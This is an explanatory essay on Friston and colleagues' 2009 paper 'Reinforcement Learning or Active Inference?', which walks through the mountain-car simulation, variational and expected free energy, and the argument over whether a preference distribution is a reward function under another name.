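# Karl Friston's "Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?" and the case against reward functions

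## How the 2009 paper solved a control problem without reward

Active inference is a theory of behaviour from neuroscience which holds that perception, learning and action all serve one purpose, to reduce the mismatch between what an organism's internal model predicts and what it senses. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, has developed it with colleagues since the mid-2000s as part of a wider proposal about living things called the free-energy principle.

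The more familiar theory of learned behaviour is reinforcement learning, which psychologists use to model animals and engineers use to train machines. A reinforcement learning agent (any system that senses its surroundings and acts on them) receives numbers called rewards and learns to behave in ways that maximise their total. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, questioned whether rewards are needed. They took a standard test from reinforcement learning, in which a car has to park on a hill that its engine cannot climb directly, and solved it with an agent that never receives a reward. It remains open to dispute whether they eliminated the reward function or moved it to a part of the set-up where it has another name.

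### Reward, value and the mountain car

A reward function is a rule that gives each state of the world, or each transition between states, a number. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The value function gives the total reward that an agent can expect from a given state onwards, and it lets the agent put up with a bad moment for the sake of a better one later. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, a later defence of the same programme, write the connection between the three like this:

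$$V(x) = \max_a \Big\{ r(x) + \sum_{x'} T(x' \mid x, a)\, V(x') \Big\}$$

Here $r(x)$ is the reward in state $x$, and $T(x' \mid x, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $x$ to $x'$. The worth of a state, $V(x)$, is its own reward plus the expected worth of the next state under the best action. This is the Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman, who pioneered the method in the 1950s. A policy that always picks the maximising action is Bellman optimal, meaning that no other policy earns more expected reward from any state. The equation is difficult to solve because $V$ appears on both sides, so the agent needs to know the worth of other states to choose the action that determines the worth of this one. Engineers solve it by working backwards from the goal, or they let the agent learn $V$ by trial and error, which can take a great many attempts.

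The mountain car problem shows why a value function is useful. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (Rangarajan and Rao, 2026) describes the usual version. The car starts at the bottom of a valley between two hills and can push left, push right or coast. An attempt ends when the car gets over the right-hand hill or after 200 steps, and each step brings a reward of −1 until the car arrives. The engine is too weak for a direct climb, so the car has to back up the left-hand hill first to gain speed on the way down. An agent that only tried to get closer to the goal would stay stuck. An agent that follows the value function can escape, because under this reward the value of a state is in effect minus the number of steps left, and a car high on the left-hand hill has fewer steps left than a car at rest in the valley.

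### From survival to free energy

Friston and colleagues begin with survival. A fish persists as a fish only within a narrow range of conditions, most of them in water. Any creature that lasts must therefore keep to a small part of all the states it could be in. Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution $p(x)$ spreads over states:

$$H = -\int p(x) \ln p(x)\, dx$$

A creature that keeps to a few states has low entropy. The paper then assumes ergodicity, which means that over a long enough time one creature visits states in the same proportions as a large crowd of copies would occupy them at a single moment. Entropy then equals the long-run average of $-\ln p(x)$ along the creature's own path. This quantity is called surprise, a technical term that doesn't refer to the feeling. An event with probability one half has a surprise of 0.69, and one with probability one in a hundred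 has a surprise of 4.6. A creature therefore persists by keeping its average surprise low.

A creature has no direct access to its state, only to its senses. So the argument passes from states to observations, on the further assumption that natural selection has supplied senses that track the relevant states well. Even then the creature cannot calculate how surprising an observation $o$ is, because that would mean adding up every hidden state of the world that could have produced it. What it can have is a generative model, a probabilistic model of how hidden states $s$ produce observations, together with a current belief $q(s)$ about which state holds. From these it can calculate variational free energy, which Ueltzhöffer (2017), in *Deep Active Inference*, writes in two equivalent forms:

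$$F = -\ln p(o) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\big] = \mathbb{E}_q\big[-\ln p(o \mid s)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s)\big]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so free energy can never fall below surprise. An agent that reduces its free energy therefore lowers an upper bound on its surprise.

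The first form shows what perception does. With the observation fixed, the only thing the agent can change is the divergence between its belief and the belief that the evidence warrants, so lowering free energy means improving the belief. Learning does the same more slowly, by adjusting the model's parameters. The second form shows what action does. Action cannot touch beliefs directly, but it can change $o$, and free energy falls when the new observation is one that the model made likely. Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, put the rule for action in one line:

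$$\dot{a} = -\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

Action performs gradient descent on free energy. In the simulations, where all noise is Gaussian, this means that the agent acts to minimize the differences between predicted and actual sensations, each weighted by its precision (the inverse variance of the prediction). The generative model contains no actions. It predicts sensations, and the agent acts to make those predictions come true. "Predicts" and "expects" here refer to probabilities in the model.

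The argument uses the letter $p$ for two different things. In the entropy formula, it stands for how often the agent visits each state. In the free energy formula, it stands for the probabilities that the agent's model assigns. Low average surprise under the model implies low entropy, but not the reverse, because average surprise equals the true entropy of the observations plus the divergence of the model from the truth. However, any narrow set of states can satisfy this requirement. A car that expects to sit at the bottom of a valley and stays there meets it as fully as a car that expects to be on a hilltop and gets there.

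A well-known objection to the theory is that an agent trying to avoid surprise should find a dark room and stay there. Friston and colleagues report that their friends and colleagues always raise this, and they partly accept it, calling it "a nice description of going to bed". They reply that nobody can stay there indefinitely, because the world changes and the person eventually becomes dehydrated or develops low blood sugar, which are surprising states for a body like ours. In *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy* (2018), the blogger Scott Alexander answered that this describes a world where everyone really wants to lie in bed and grudgingly gets up to stay alive, which is easy to imagine but is not what we observe.

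Alexander is right about the reply as it stands, but the definition of surprise provides a better one. Surprise is always relative to a generative model, so an agent whose model predicts light, company and regular meals finds the dark room surprising. This answers the objection only for agents with suitable predictions, and an agent without them does go to the dark room. Ueltzhöffer built a mountain-car agent on the same principles and noted that, without further help, it would look for a stable equilibrium with its environment and settle there. To get it up the hill, Ueltzhöffer had to "instil some concrete goals", and the 2009 experiment is essentially a method for doing that.

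### How the car learned what to expect

The authors first show the principle in a simple example. They give an agent a generative model whose states move on a Lorenz attractor, a chaotic path that loops endlessly around two centres. In the agent's actual environment, its states decay to rest if left alone. The authors set the precision of the agent's expectations about motion very high (a standard deviation of 0.00034), so it cannot easily revise its beliefs to remove the mismatch between expected and actual motion. Instead, it acts to move itself around the loops. When the authors add outside forces, the agent's action cancels them and the path hardly changes.

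A designer can easily write a complete path into the model by hand for a Lorenz attractor, but this is hard for a task where only the destination is known. For the mountain car, the authors therefore start from a desired density, a probability distribution over positions and velocities that specifies where they want the car to end up. Later papers call this a preference distribution. The density is a narrow bell curve centred on the parking place, at position $x = 1$ on the right-hand hill. The valley floor is at $x = -0.5$. At $x = 0$, the slope pushes back with a force equal to the engine's maximum.

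Four things act on the car's velocity $v$: gravity along the slope $b(x)$, friction, outside pushes $u$, and a limited force that combines the agent's action $a$ with an extra control term $c$. With $\kappa$ for the strength of friction, this comes to

$$\dot{v} = b(x) - \kappa v + u + \sigma\big(a + c(x, v)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ squashes whatever goes into it, so that the combined force can never exceed the engine's limit. The term $c$ belongs to the environment and not to the agent. It is a second-order polynomial in position and velocity, and its coefficients $\theta$ are the authors' to choose. They choose them so that the distribution in which the car eventually settles comes as close as possible to the desired density $Q$:

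$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,Q(x, v)\,\|\,p(x, v \mid \theta)\,\big]$$

To find the settled distribution for a given $\theta$, they use the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a cloud of copies of the car would spread and drift. They run it until the cloud stops changing. A general-purpose search then improves $\theta$. In the resulting landscape, forces help a car on the valley floor roll up the left-hand hill, then down and across, until it comes to rest at $x = 1$.

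The authors fix the agent's action at zero throughout training. In each of 16 trials, lasting 32 time bins, they push the car with a random force, and the agent senses the car being knocked away from the parking place and carried back to it. The agent knows about the pushes. It also starts with the correct form of the equations, so it only has to learn the coefficients. After 16 trials its estimates roughly match the values the authors used to build the landscape, so in effect it has learned that cars end up at the hilltop.

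The authors then remove the helpful forces, leaving the car on the ordinary hill. They turn action on and stop the model from learning further. At the valley floor, the agent predicts a drift to the left, because the car drifted left there in training, but it senses none. It reduces this mismatch by pushing the car left, and it keeps correcting mismatches as the car climbs the left-hand slope, comes back down and climbs to the goal. There, the car still needs a small, steady push to keep it from sliding back. The agent never looks ahead, compares plans or seeks out information. Friston added those abilities later, using a different quantity.

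Freezing the model matters because an agent whose predictions fail can change either the world or its model. An agent still free to learn might have found out that ordinary hills do not carry cars upwards, and stopped expecting it. Eli Sennesh, a researcher who works with these methods, called the procedure "downright cheating" in the discussion of Alexander's essay, because the car learns with only perception allowed and then acts with perceptual updating turned off. That slightly overstates it, since the agent still estimates its position and velocity during the test. Friston and colleagues also say openly that they precluded further learning, and add that it would be interesting to see the agent adapt. The main criticism still holds, however. The agent keeps its goal on the real hill because the experimenters prevent it from learning that this hill behaves differently.

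### Wind, precision and dopamine

The authors tested the trained car in a simulated wind, a random force that varied smoothly over several seconds. The agent did not expect wind, so its action cancelled the force almost exactly, and the car parked as before. Friston and Ao later argued that this is a general advantage, because a conventional optimal policy can recover from a disturbance but does not actively cancel it. The simulation is a fair illustration of that claim but not a comparison, since no reinforcement learning agent drove the same hill in the same wind.

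A second test lowered the precision, or confidence, that the agent assigned to its learned expectations about motion. Its behaviour broke down in three stages as precision fell. At first the car rocked back and forth until it had more momentum than it needed before climbing. Then it shuttled repeatedly at the bottom of the valley. Finally, it stopped resisting gravity and stayed put, because its predictions now changed to fit its sensory input instead of driving action.

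From this, Friston and colleagues suggest that dopamine encodes precision. The standard account, which *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) traces to 1997 recordings by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, is that dopamine neurons signal the difference between expected and actual value. The precision account would explain why the loss of dopamine in Parkinson's disease leaves people unable to start movements, and why striking stimuli that bring no reward can also excite dopamine neurons. The car's three stages resemble Parkinson's symptoms, but the paper has no neural data that would decide between the two accounts.

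### Value as negative free energy

Having done without a value function, Friston and colleagues say what they think value is. In optimal control, the engineering theory behind the Bellman equation, the best action at each moment is the one that climbs the value function fastest. In active inference, action goes down free energy. Put side by side, the two rules suggest that value is simply negative free energy:

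$$V = -F$$

Valuable states are then unsurprising ones. Rewards are, in the authors' words, "just sensory states that are visited frequently", and do not draw the agent towards valuable states.

This reverses the usual order of explanation, with a serious drawback. An untrained car left alone spends its time on the valley floor, so this definition assigns high value to the valley floor. Only the desired density favours the hilltop, and it comes from outside $V = -F$. The authors partly acknowledge this when they remark that it would be tautological to call an evolved creature's habitual states optimal.

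Friston, Adams and Montague answer the charge of tautology by directing it at reinforcement learning. They write that optimal behaviour is behaviour that maximises value, and that value is whatever optimal behaviour maximises. This is a fair complaint against a psychologist who infers an animal's rewards from its behaviour and then uses those rewards to explain the same behaviour. It doesn't apply to an engineer, who writes the reward function before training starts and can check afterwards how much reward the agent collected.

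### Whose desired states?

Friston and colleagues raise the most serious objection to their experiment in the 2009 paper itself. They write that it could be said that "we have done all the hard work in creating ...". They grant that this environment specifies an optimal policy, and even describe the desired density as a value function of states.

In the equation of motion, the agent's action $a$ and the control term $c$ go into the same squashing function. During training, $a$ is zero and $c$ supplies the force. On the ordinary hill, $c$ is zero, so $a$ has to supply it. An agent that sets $a$ equal to the old $c(x, v)$ at every moment reproduces the training motion exactly. $c(x, v)$ is a policy, because it specifies how hard to push in each state. Friston and his coauthors found that policy by numerical search before the agent existed, and it already included the solution to the puzzle,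 which is to back up first. The agent recovers the policy by watching its effects.

Looking back on the 2009 simulation, Friston and Ao place this kind of training "in the context of supervised learning". They describe reinforcement learning as the harder problem, since there the agent gets only labels that mark states as attractive or costly. So the small number of trials is poor evidence against reinforcement learning. An agent that is shown a solution, as this one was sixteen times, should need fewer trials than one that has to find it over several hundred attempts.

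The authors answer that all this work belongs to the designers: "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent". In their account, the agent only improves its model of what it senses, and it may be a category error to say that it optimises a policy. This describes the simulation correctly, but it is a weak argument against reward functions because it applies equally well to the ordinary mountain-car agent. A designer wanted that car on the hill too, and set a reward of −1 per step. The trained policy turns positions and velocities into pushes, and it can do so without any representation of the reward that shaped it. While learning, the ordinary agent receives rewards for its own attempts and the 2009 agent is shown the desired motion, but in both cases somebody outside has decided what counts as success.

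The authors also reply that there is no desired density in nature, and that a creature's desirable states are just those it can go on occupying. This may be enough for a theory of animals, provided that evolution can do what the authors did with their search. It doesn't help someone building a machine, who has to get the expectations from somewhere. In later work on the same car, Ueltzhöffer hard-wires a prior expectation that the car will be at $x = 1$ for the last ten of 30 time steps, and compares this prior to the fixed limits on carbon dioxide in the blood. In *Bayesian policy selection using active inference* (2019), the researchers steer the car to the top by hand five times and take the preferred states from those runs, which they describe as equivalent to a sparse reward signal at the summit.

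Friston's own second attempt at the problem is the most telling. Friston and Ao drop the training environment altogether and give the agent a cost function:

$$c(x) = 1 - 32\, e^{-64 (x - 1)^2}$$

The cost $c$ is positive everywhere except within about 0.23 of the parking place, where it turns sharply negative. (This $c$ differs from the control term in the 2009 paper.) The agent's model treats cost as negative friction, so the agent expects the car to speed up wherever cost is positive and to brake hard where it is negative. The agent acts to make these expectations true, so the car speeds around the valley until it reaches the parking place by chance and stays there. The agent needs no practice trials, although it knows the shape of the hill in advance. Friston and Ao say that evolution or engineering equips every agent with such a cost function.

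By a strict definition this is still not a reward function, because the agent does not add up cost over time and minimise the total. The authors admit that their scheme is less efficient at minimising total cost than conventional control. The scheme does without the Bellman equation and the value function that solves it, but it still needs a rule, written by the designer, that gives each state a number according to how desirable it is. In 2012 Friston, Adams and Montague described a more modest programme than the 2009 title suggests. They no longer offered a rival to optimal control, and aimed to accommodate it within active inference by absorbing its cost functions into the agent's prior beliefs. Rangarajan and Rao's 2026 active inference agent drives the same car using the benchmark's ordinary reward of −1 per step.

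## How expected free energy scores a plan

The mountain-car agent of 2009 could neither compare possible futures nor gather information before committing itself. In *Active inference and learning* (2016), Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues use the example of an owl to show why an agent might need to do both. An owl hunting a field mouse it cannot see should first move to a vantage point overhead and look. A function that gives each place a fixed value cannot produce this behaviour, because the vantage point is worth visiting only while the owl is unsure where the mouse is.

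In 2015 Friston and several coauthors proposed scoring whole plans instead. A plan is a fixed sequence of actions, such as "go left, then left again". Active inference papers usually call this a policy, although it doesn't specify an action for each state. A plan's score is its expected free energy, and lower is better.

### Two ways of writing the score

Variational free energy depends on an observation, and future observations haven't happened yet. The agent therefore uses its generative model to predict what it would observe under each plan, and averages over the possibilities. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write the score for a single time step as

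$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln q(s\mid\pi) - \ln \tilde p(o,s)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the plan and $q(s\mid\pi)$ is the agent's prediction of the hidden state the plan would lead to. The tilde marks a deliberately biased model, $\tilde p(o,s) = \tilde p(o)\,q(s\mid o,\pi)$. Its first factor, $\tilde p(o)$, is the preference distribution, which gives high probability to the observations the agent is meant to bring about. Its second factor is the agent's unbiased belief about the hidden state, given the plan and an observation. For a plan with several steps, the agent adds up the steps' scores.

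Substituting the biased model into the definition splits the score into two parts:

$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid\pi)\big]}_{\text{epistemic value}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln \tilde p(o)\big]}_{\text{pragmatic value}}$$

Epistemic value measures how much the agent expects the observation to change its beliefs about the hidden state. It is zero if the agent can learn nothing from the plan. Pragmatic value is the average log probability of the plan's observations under the preference distribution. Expected free energy subtracts both values, so a plan scores lower when it is expected to yield information, preferred observations or both.

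The same number also comes out of a different sum:

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,\tilde p(o)\big]}_{\text{risk}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H[p(o\mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Risk is the distance between the observations the agent predicts and the ones it prefers. Ambiguity is how unpredictable the observations would still be even if the agent knew the hidden state, as with an instrument whose needle jumps at random. The two sums agree because the information an observation gives about the hidden state equals the observation's total unpredictability minus its ambiguity. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues point out that risk plus ambiguity is easier to calculate.

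An agent may also be unsure about the model itself, whose parameters $\theta$ describe how the world works. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, a 2026 paper on exploration, writes the score with three terms for this reason. It calls information about hidden states salience and information about parameters novelty. Novelty enters with a minus sign too:

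$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{q(o,s\mid\pi)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(\theta\mid o,s,\pi)\,\|\,q(\theta)\big]$$

A signpost that shows where the food is today provides salience. Finding the food and checking whether the signpost was right provides novelty, because the agent learns how much to trust such signposts.

### A worked example

In an invented example, food lies behind one of two doors, left or right, with equal odds. Neither door will open yet. The agent can plan either to stay put, which guarantees quiet, or to read a sign that correctly names the door with the food. Its preference distribution gives food 0.3, quiet 0.3, "sign says left" 0.2 and "sign says right" 0.2.

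Staying put scores $-\ln 0.3 = 1.204$ and gives the agent no information. Reading the sign produces one of two messages, each with a preferred probability of 0.2, so the pragmatic part of the score is $-\ln 0.2 = 1.609$. The agent also learns which of two equally likely possibilities is true, which lowers the score by $\ln 2 = 0.693$. The total is 0.916, so reading the sign has the better (lower) score even though the agent prefers quiet to either message.

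Two variations show what the terms do. In one, the agent already knows where the food is. In the other, the sign is broken and points left or right at random.

| Plan | Minus pragmatic value | Epistemic value | Risk | Ambiguity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 1.204 | 0 | 1.204 | 0 | 1.204 |
| Read the sign | 1.609 | 0.693 | 0.916 | 0 | 0.916 |
| Read the sign, food already located | 1.609 | 0 | 1.609 | 0 | 1.609 |
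| Read a broken sign | 1.609 | 0 | 0.916 | 0.693 | 1.609 |

The agent turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax function, which gives every plan some chance but favours low scores:

$$P(\pi) = \frac{e^{-\gamma G(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'} e^{-\gamma G(\pi')}}$$

The precision $\gamma$ sets how strongly the agent favours the better plan. The agent reads the sign with probability 0.57 when $\gamma = 1$ and 0.76 when $\gamma = 4$. Once it knows where the food is, staying put becomes the better plan, and the agent chooses it with probability 0.60 at $\gamma = 1$.

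The score counts the sign's information in full, even though the doors stay shut whatever the sign says. An agent that follows this score therefore seeks information even when it can't use it.

### Exploration without an added bonus

Any agent that learns has to divide its effort between exploring and exploiting what it already knows. Designers of reinforcement learning agents often add a separate bonus for exploring. Friston claims that expected free energy makes the bonus unnecessary because it scores plans on both. While the agent is uncertain, epistemic value can outweigh pragmatic value. As the agent learns, epistemic value shrinks towards zero, and its choice of plan comes to depend on pragmatic value.

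The two-door agent behaves like this only because of the numbers in its preference distribution. If the designer had given quiet a probability of 0.5 and each message 0.1, staying put would score 0.693 and reading the sign 1.609. At $\gamma = 1$, the probability of reading the sign would then fall from 0.57 to 0.29. The designer therefore still sets the balance by choosing how sharply the preferences differ, even though there is no separate bonus to tune.

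Friston's group tests the claim with a T-maze, which Thomas Parr and Friston describe in *Generalised free energy and active inference*. One arm holds a reward, and another holds nothing, which the agent's preferences make aversive. The third always holds a cue that shows where the reward is. The start and the cue's location are neutral, so visiting the cue uses a move without reaching anything the agent prefers. In a simulation of the task in *Making the Environment an Informative Place*, the agent went to the cue first and then to the correct arm, where it collected the reward most of the time. Over repeated trials it became sure of the reward's location and stopped consulting the cue. An agent that ignored its own uncertainty would have gone straight to one of the other two arms and missed the reward about half the time, at least until it had learned by trial and error.

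*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) measured this in a variant of the maze. Over 200 episodes, three planners that included an information term visited the cue every time and always reached the correct arm. Two planners without the term never visited the cue and reached the correct arm 48% and 52% of the time.

The second maze is a harder test because it offers a safe alternative. The agent can retreat for a certain payoff of 0.33 or try for a goal worth 1, but a wrong guess about the goal's location loses 1. A cue reveals the location, but visiting it uses a step and carries a small penalty. Chance also affects where the agent's moves take it. With the standard method, which scores fixed plans by expected free energy, the agent visited the cue in only 66% of episodes and succeeded in 61%. With two methods that allow for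 the agent's later reactions, it always visited the cue and succeeded in 94% and 100% of episodes.

The standard method struggles because a fixed sequence of actions cannot include the instruction "go left if the cue says left", so each complete plan looks worse than what the agent would do after reading the cue. Epistemic value partly makes up for this, but not reliably. In a third environment, where an agent had to find a key and unlock a door, planners succeeded in 89% of episodes both with and without the information terms, probably because the agent saw what it needed on the way.

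### Does free energy produce the information term?

These results show that an information term can be useful. Friston's argument for it is more ambitious. He argues that an agent that minimises free energy can only consistently expect to choose plans that minimise free energy in the future, and that this means minimising expected free energy. Millidge and colleagues accept that agents minimise free energy, but deny that minimising it in the future means minimising expected free energy.

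Their objection turns on one symbol. Variational free energy compares the model with the agent's belief after it has seen the observation. A natural extension to the future keeps that belief in place, and they call the result the free energy of the future:

$$\mathrm{FEF}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln q(s\mid o,\pi) - \ln \tilde p(o,s)\big]$$

Expected free energy has $q(s\mid\pi)$, the belief before the observation, where this formula has $q(s\mid o,\pi)$. The average difference between the two is exactly the expected information gain:

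$$G(\pi) = \mathrm{FEF}(\pi) - \text{expected information gain}$$

The information term comes from how expected free energy is defined. The free energy of the future is still an upper bound on expected surprise under the preference distribution, which was the original justification for minimising free energy. When the agent's inference is accurate, expected free energy lies below that surprise, and the agent can lower it by gathering information without making its observations any less surprising.

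In the two-door example, the free energy of the future is 1.204 for staying put and 1.609 for reading the sign, so staying put is preferred because its value is lower. The information gained from the sign does not improve the score, which is enough for the objection to succeed. Millidge and colleagues make the stronger claim that their quantity actively discourages exploration, because one way of splitting it up contains the information gain with a plus sign. In this example, however, an equal reduction in the other part of the split cancels that penalty.

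Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which measures the KL divergence between what the agent predicts and what it desires. It has the same epistemic term as expected free energy and a clearer rationale, but it adds an attraction to unpredictable observations. In the two-door example, this gives the working sign and the broken sign the same score, 0.916, so the agent has no reason to prefer the informative one. Millidge and colleagues do not argue against using expected free energy as an objective. They also leave open that a derivation of it might exist in continuous time, or for agents that model how their learning at one step affects later ones.

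The literature contains four versions of expected free energy. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues asked whether a single definition yields all four. Risk over observations plus ambiguity does, if the relation between states and observations is the same in the preferred world as in the real one. But nobody has rigorously justified that definition, and the condition limits what an agent can prefer. For example, if a sensor reports "left" or "right" and is correct 80% of the time, no preference over states can give the report "left" a probability of 0.9. A definition that uses risk over hidden states has a justification but yields only two of the four versions.

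### Derivations since 2025

Friston had already offered a different foundation for expected free energy in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), which derives it as an upper bound on the surprise of a system's future states, assuming the system converges to a steady state. Millidge and colleagues replied that this argument replaces one quantity that needs justifying with another, the Gibbs free energy.

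*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) defends the difference that Millidge and colleagues noticed. In Kiefer's account, the agent uses expected free energy to set a prior belief about which plan it will follow, then combines this prior with ordinary variational free energy. This prior has to use beliefs formed before the observations arrive, so $q(s\mid\pi)$ belongs in the formula. This explains why the two free energies can differ without contradiction. It doesn't show that a prior over plans must favour information, since an agent could equally well start from a prior based on the free energy of the future.

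A more technical answer came from de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), and Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries refined it the following year under the same title. They leave variational free energy as it is and change the model. Besides the preference distribution, they multiply the generative model by three "epistemic priors":

$$w(\pi) \propto e^{H[q(s\mid\pi)]}, \qquad w(s) \propto e^{-\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta\mid s)}H[q(o\mid s,\theta)]}, \qquad w(o,s) \propto e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q(\theta\mid o,s)\,\|\,q(\theta\mid s)]}$$

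The first favours plans that keep many future states open, the second favours states with predictable observations, and the third favours observations that are informative about the model's parameters. The ordinary variational free energy of this enlarged model then equals the average expected free energy of the agent's plans, plus a penalty for changing beliefs and a constant. An agent can therefore perceive, learn and plan by minimising one kind of quantity.

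This makes the theory more unified, but the information-seeking comes from the priors, which Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries say they constructed so that expected free energy would result. The priors are also unusual because they depend on $q$, the belief the agent is trying to compute, whereas a prior is normally what an agent assumes before it starts.

Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, make the additions explicit. They rewrite the free energy of the enlarged model, $F_w$, as the free energy of a model with preferences only, $F_{\text{pref}}$, plus a set of entropy terms:

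$$F_w = F_{\text{pref}} + \sum_t \Big( 2H[q(o_t\mid s_t,\theta)] - H[q(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_t)] - H[q(o_t\mid s_t)] \Big)$$

Without the sum, the agent performs ordinary inference with preferences and has no drive to gather information. They show that even with the sum, the agent needs a further correction to plan properly, because otherwise it can assume that chance events will go its way. They attribute everything distinctive about active inference to the choice of these corrections. The recent derivations therefore confirm Millidge and colleagues' objection more than they answer it. The derivations show how to write expected free energy as variational free energy once someone decides to include the information terms, but they give no reason why a system that minimises free energy has to include them.

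The practical case for the terms is better. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues tested planners on a grid with three rocks of unknown quality. Collecting a good rock earns a reward and collecting a bad one a penalty, while leaving the grid earns a fixed reward of 1. A planner can also check a rock's quality, but the result is noisy. The planner with every term checked the rocks, collected 98.7% of the good ones and averaged a reward of 4.01. All four planners without the novelty term went straight to the exit. However, the full planner holds its beliefs about the rocks fixed while it plans, so it can't account for how a check would improve them. The novelty term compensates for this, and the experiment doesn't show whether a planner that anticipated its own learning would need the term.

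## Whether a preference distribution is a reward function under another name

Expected free energy contains a preference distribution, which someone has to supply. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, argues that supplying one differs from writing a reward function. In reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a new reward function for each task and gives it to the agent. An active inference agent, in de Vries's account, minimises the same quantity in every task, a measure of the quality of its beliefs that contains no explicit rewards. The preferences belong to the generative model, alongside the part that predicts the world, and the agent can learn the parameters of both from experience. A standard reinforcement learning agent has no principled way to resolve doubts about whether its reward function is correct, because the function is not part of what it infers.

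*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2023), which Friston coauthored, adds an argument about beliefs. An ordinary reward function depends only on the state, whereas expected free energy depends on the agent's beliefs, so it can favour the owl's vantage point only while the owl is unsure where the mouse is. The paper also treats reward as an observation like any other. For example, the designer makes a point on a screen a preferred observation, and the agent learns by counting which states produce it.

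De Vries's point about a fixed objective proves little, because reinforcement learning has one too. It maximises expected total reward in every task and changes only the reward function, just as active inference keeps the same formula for free energy and changes the preference distribution. De Vries assumes that a practitioner specifies the preferences, such as the desired future states of a cleaning robot. Learning by counting doesn't resolve doubts about the goal either, because it teaches the agent where preferred observations occur, not whether it should prefer them. The argument about beliefs is harder to answer.

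### From rewards to preferences and back

Da Costa and colleagues start with a task in which the agent can see the full state $s$ and each state has a reward $R(s)$. They turn the rewards into a preference distribution:

$$C_\beta(s) = \frac{e^{\beta R(s)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{s'} e^{\beta R(s')}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent prefers rewarding states. At $\beta = 0$ it would have no preference between states, and as $\beta$ grows, the states with the highest reward take up nearly all the probability. Taking logarithms gives $\ln C_\beta(s) = \beta R(s) - \ln Z$, so any preference distribution that gives every state some probability also defines a reward for each state, up to a scale and a constant. In a task of fixed length, neither affects which policy earns the most reward. Da Costa and colleagues write that "log priors can be interpreted as reward functions and vice-versa".

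The designer therefore supplies the same information in both frameworks, one number per state. What the agent does with the numbers differs. When it can see the state there is no ambiguity, and expected free energy is just the KL divergence between the states that the agent predicts, $Q$, and the states it prefers. Substituting the preference distribution above gives, for a single step,

$$G = D_{\mathrm{KL}}[Q \,\|\, C_\beta] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_Q[R] - H[Q] + \ln Z$$

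The last term is the same for every action, so an agent that minimises $G$ maximises the sum of its expected reward, multiplied by $\beta$, and the entropy of its outcomes. Between two actions with equal expected reward, it prefers the one whose outcome is less predictable.

### A lottery that a reward maximiser refuses

Suppose a good outcome has reward 1 and a bad one has reward 0. With $\beta = \ln 9$, about 2.2, the preference distribution assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The agent can choose the good outcome with certainty, the bad outcome with certainty, or a lottery that gives the good outcome 90% of the time and the bad one otherwise.

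| Option | Expected reward | Score at $\beta = \ln 9$ | Score at $\beta = \ln 99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome for certain | 1 | 0.105 | 0.010 |
| 90/10 lottery | 0.9 | 0 | 0.144 |
| Bad outcome for certain | 0 | 2.303 | 4.605 |

Lower scores are better, so at $\beta = \ln 9$ the agent takes the lottery, which any agent that maximises expected reward would refuse. The lottery scores zero, the best possible score, because its outcome probabilities exactly match the preference distribution. The agent treats a preference of 0.1 for the bad outcome as a target frequency of one in ten.

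Sharper preferences remove this particular mistake. Once $\beta$ exceeds about 3.25, the agent prefers the guaranteed good outcome to the 90/10 lottery. But at any finite $\beta$ it still prefers some lottery to certainty. At $\beta = \ln 99$, for example, it prefers a lottery that gives the bad outcome one time in a hundred.

No reward function that looks only at outcomes can reproduce this choice. The expected reward of a lottery is an average of its prizes, so it can never exceed the best prize, whereas here the lottery beats both. However, a reward function may also give numbers to transitions. The following rule gives a number to each move from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$:

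$$r(s, a, s') = \ln C_\beta(s') - \ln P(s' \mid s, a)$$

The average of this reward over the possible next states is exactly $-G$. At $\beta = \ln 9$, the reward is $-0.105$ for the certain good outcome and 0 for either result of the lottery, so an ordinary reward maximiser using it takes the lottery too. The reward function is unusual because half of it comes from the agent's model of the world and it changes whenever the model does, but it is still a reward function in the ordinary sense.

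### Sharper preferences and longer tasks

Da Costa and colleagues prove conditions under which the two kinds of agent act alike. They assume that the agent already knows the reward function and how its actions change the world, and they let $\beta$ go to infinity, so that the preference distribution puts all its probability on the most rewarding states. Standard active inference, which scores fixed plans, is then Bellman optimal for one-step tasks but not, in general, for longer ones.

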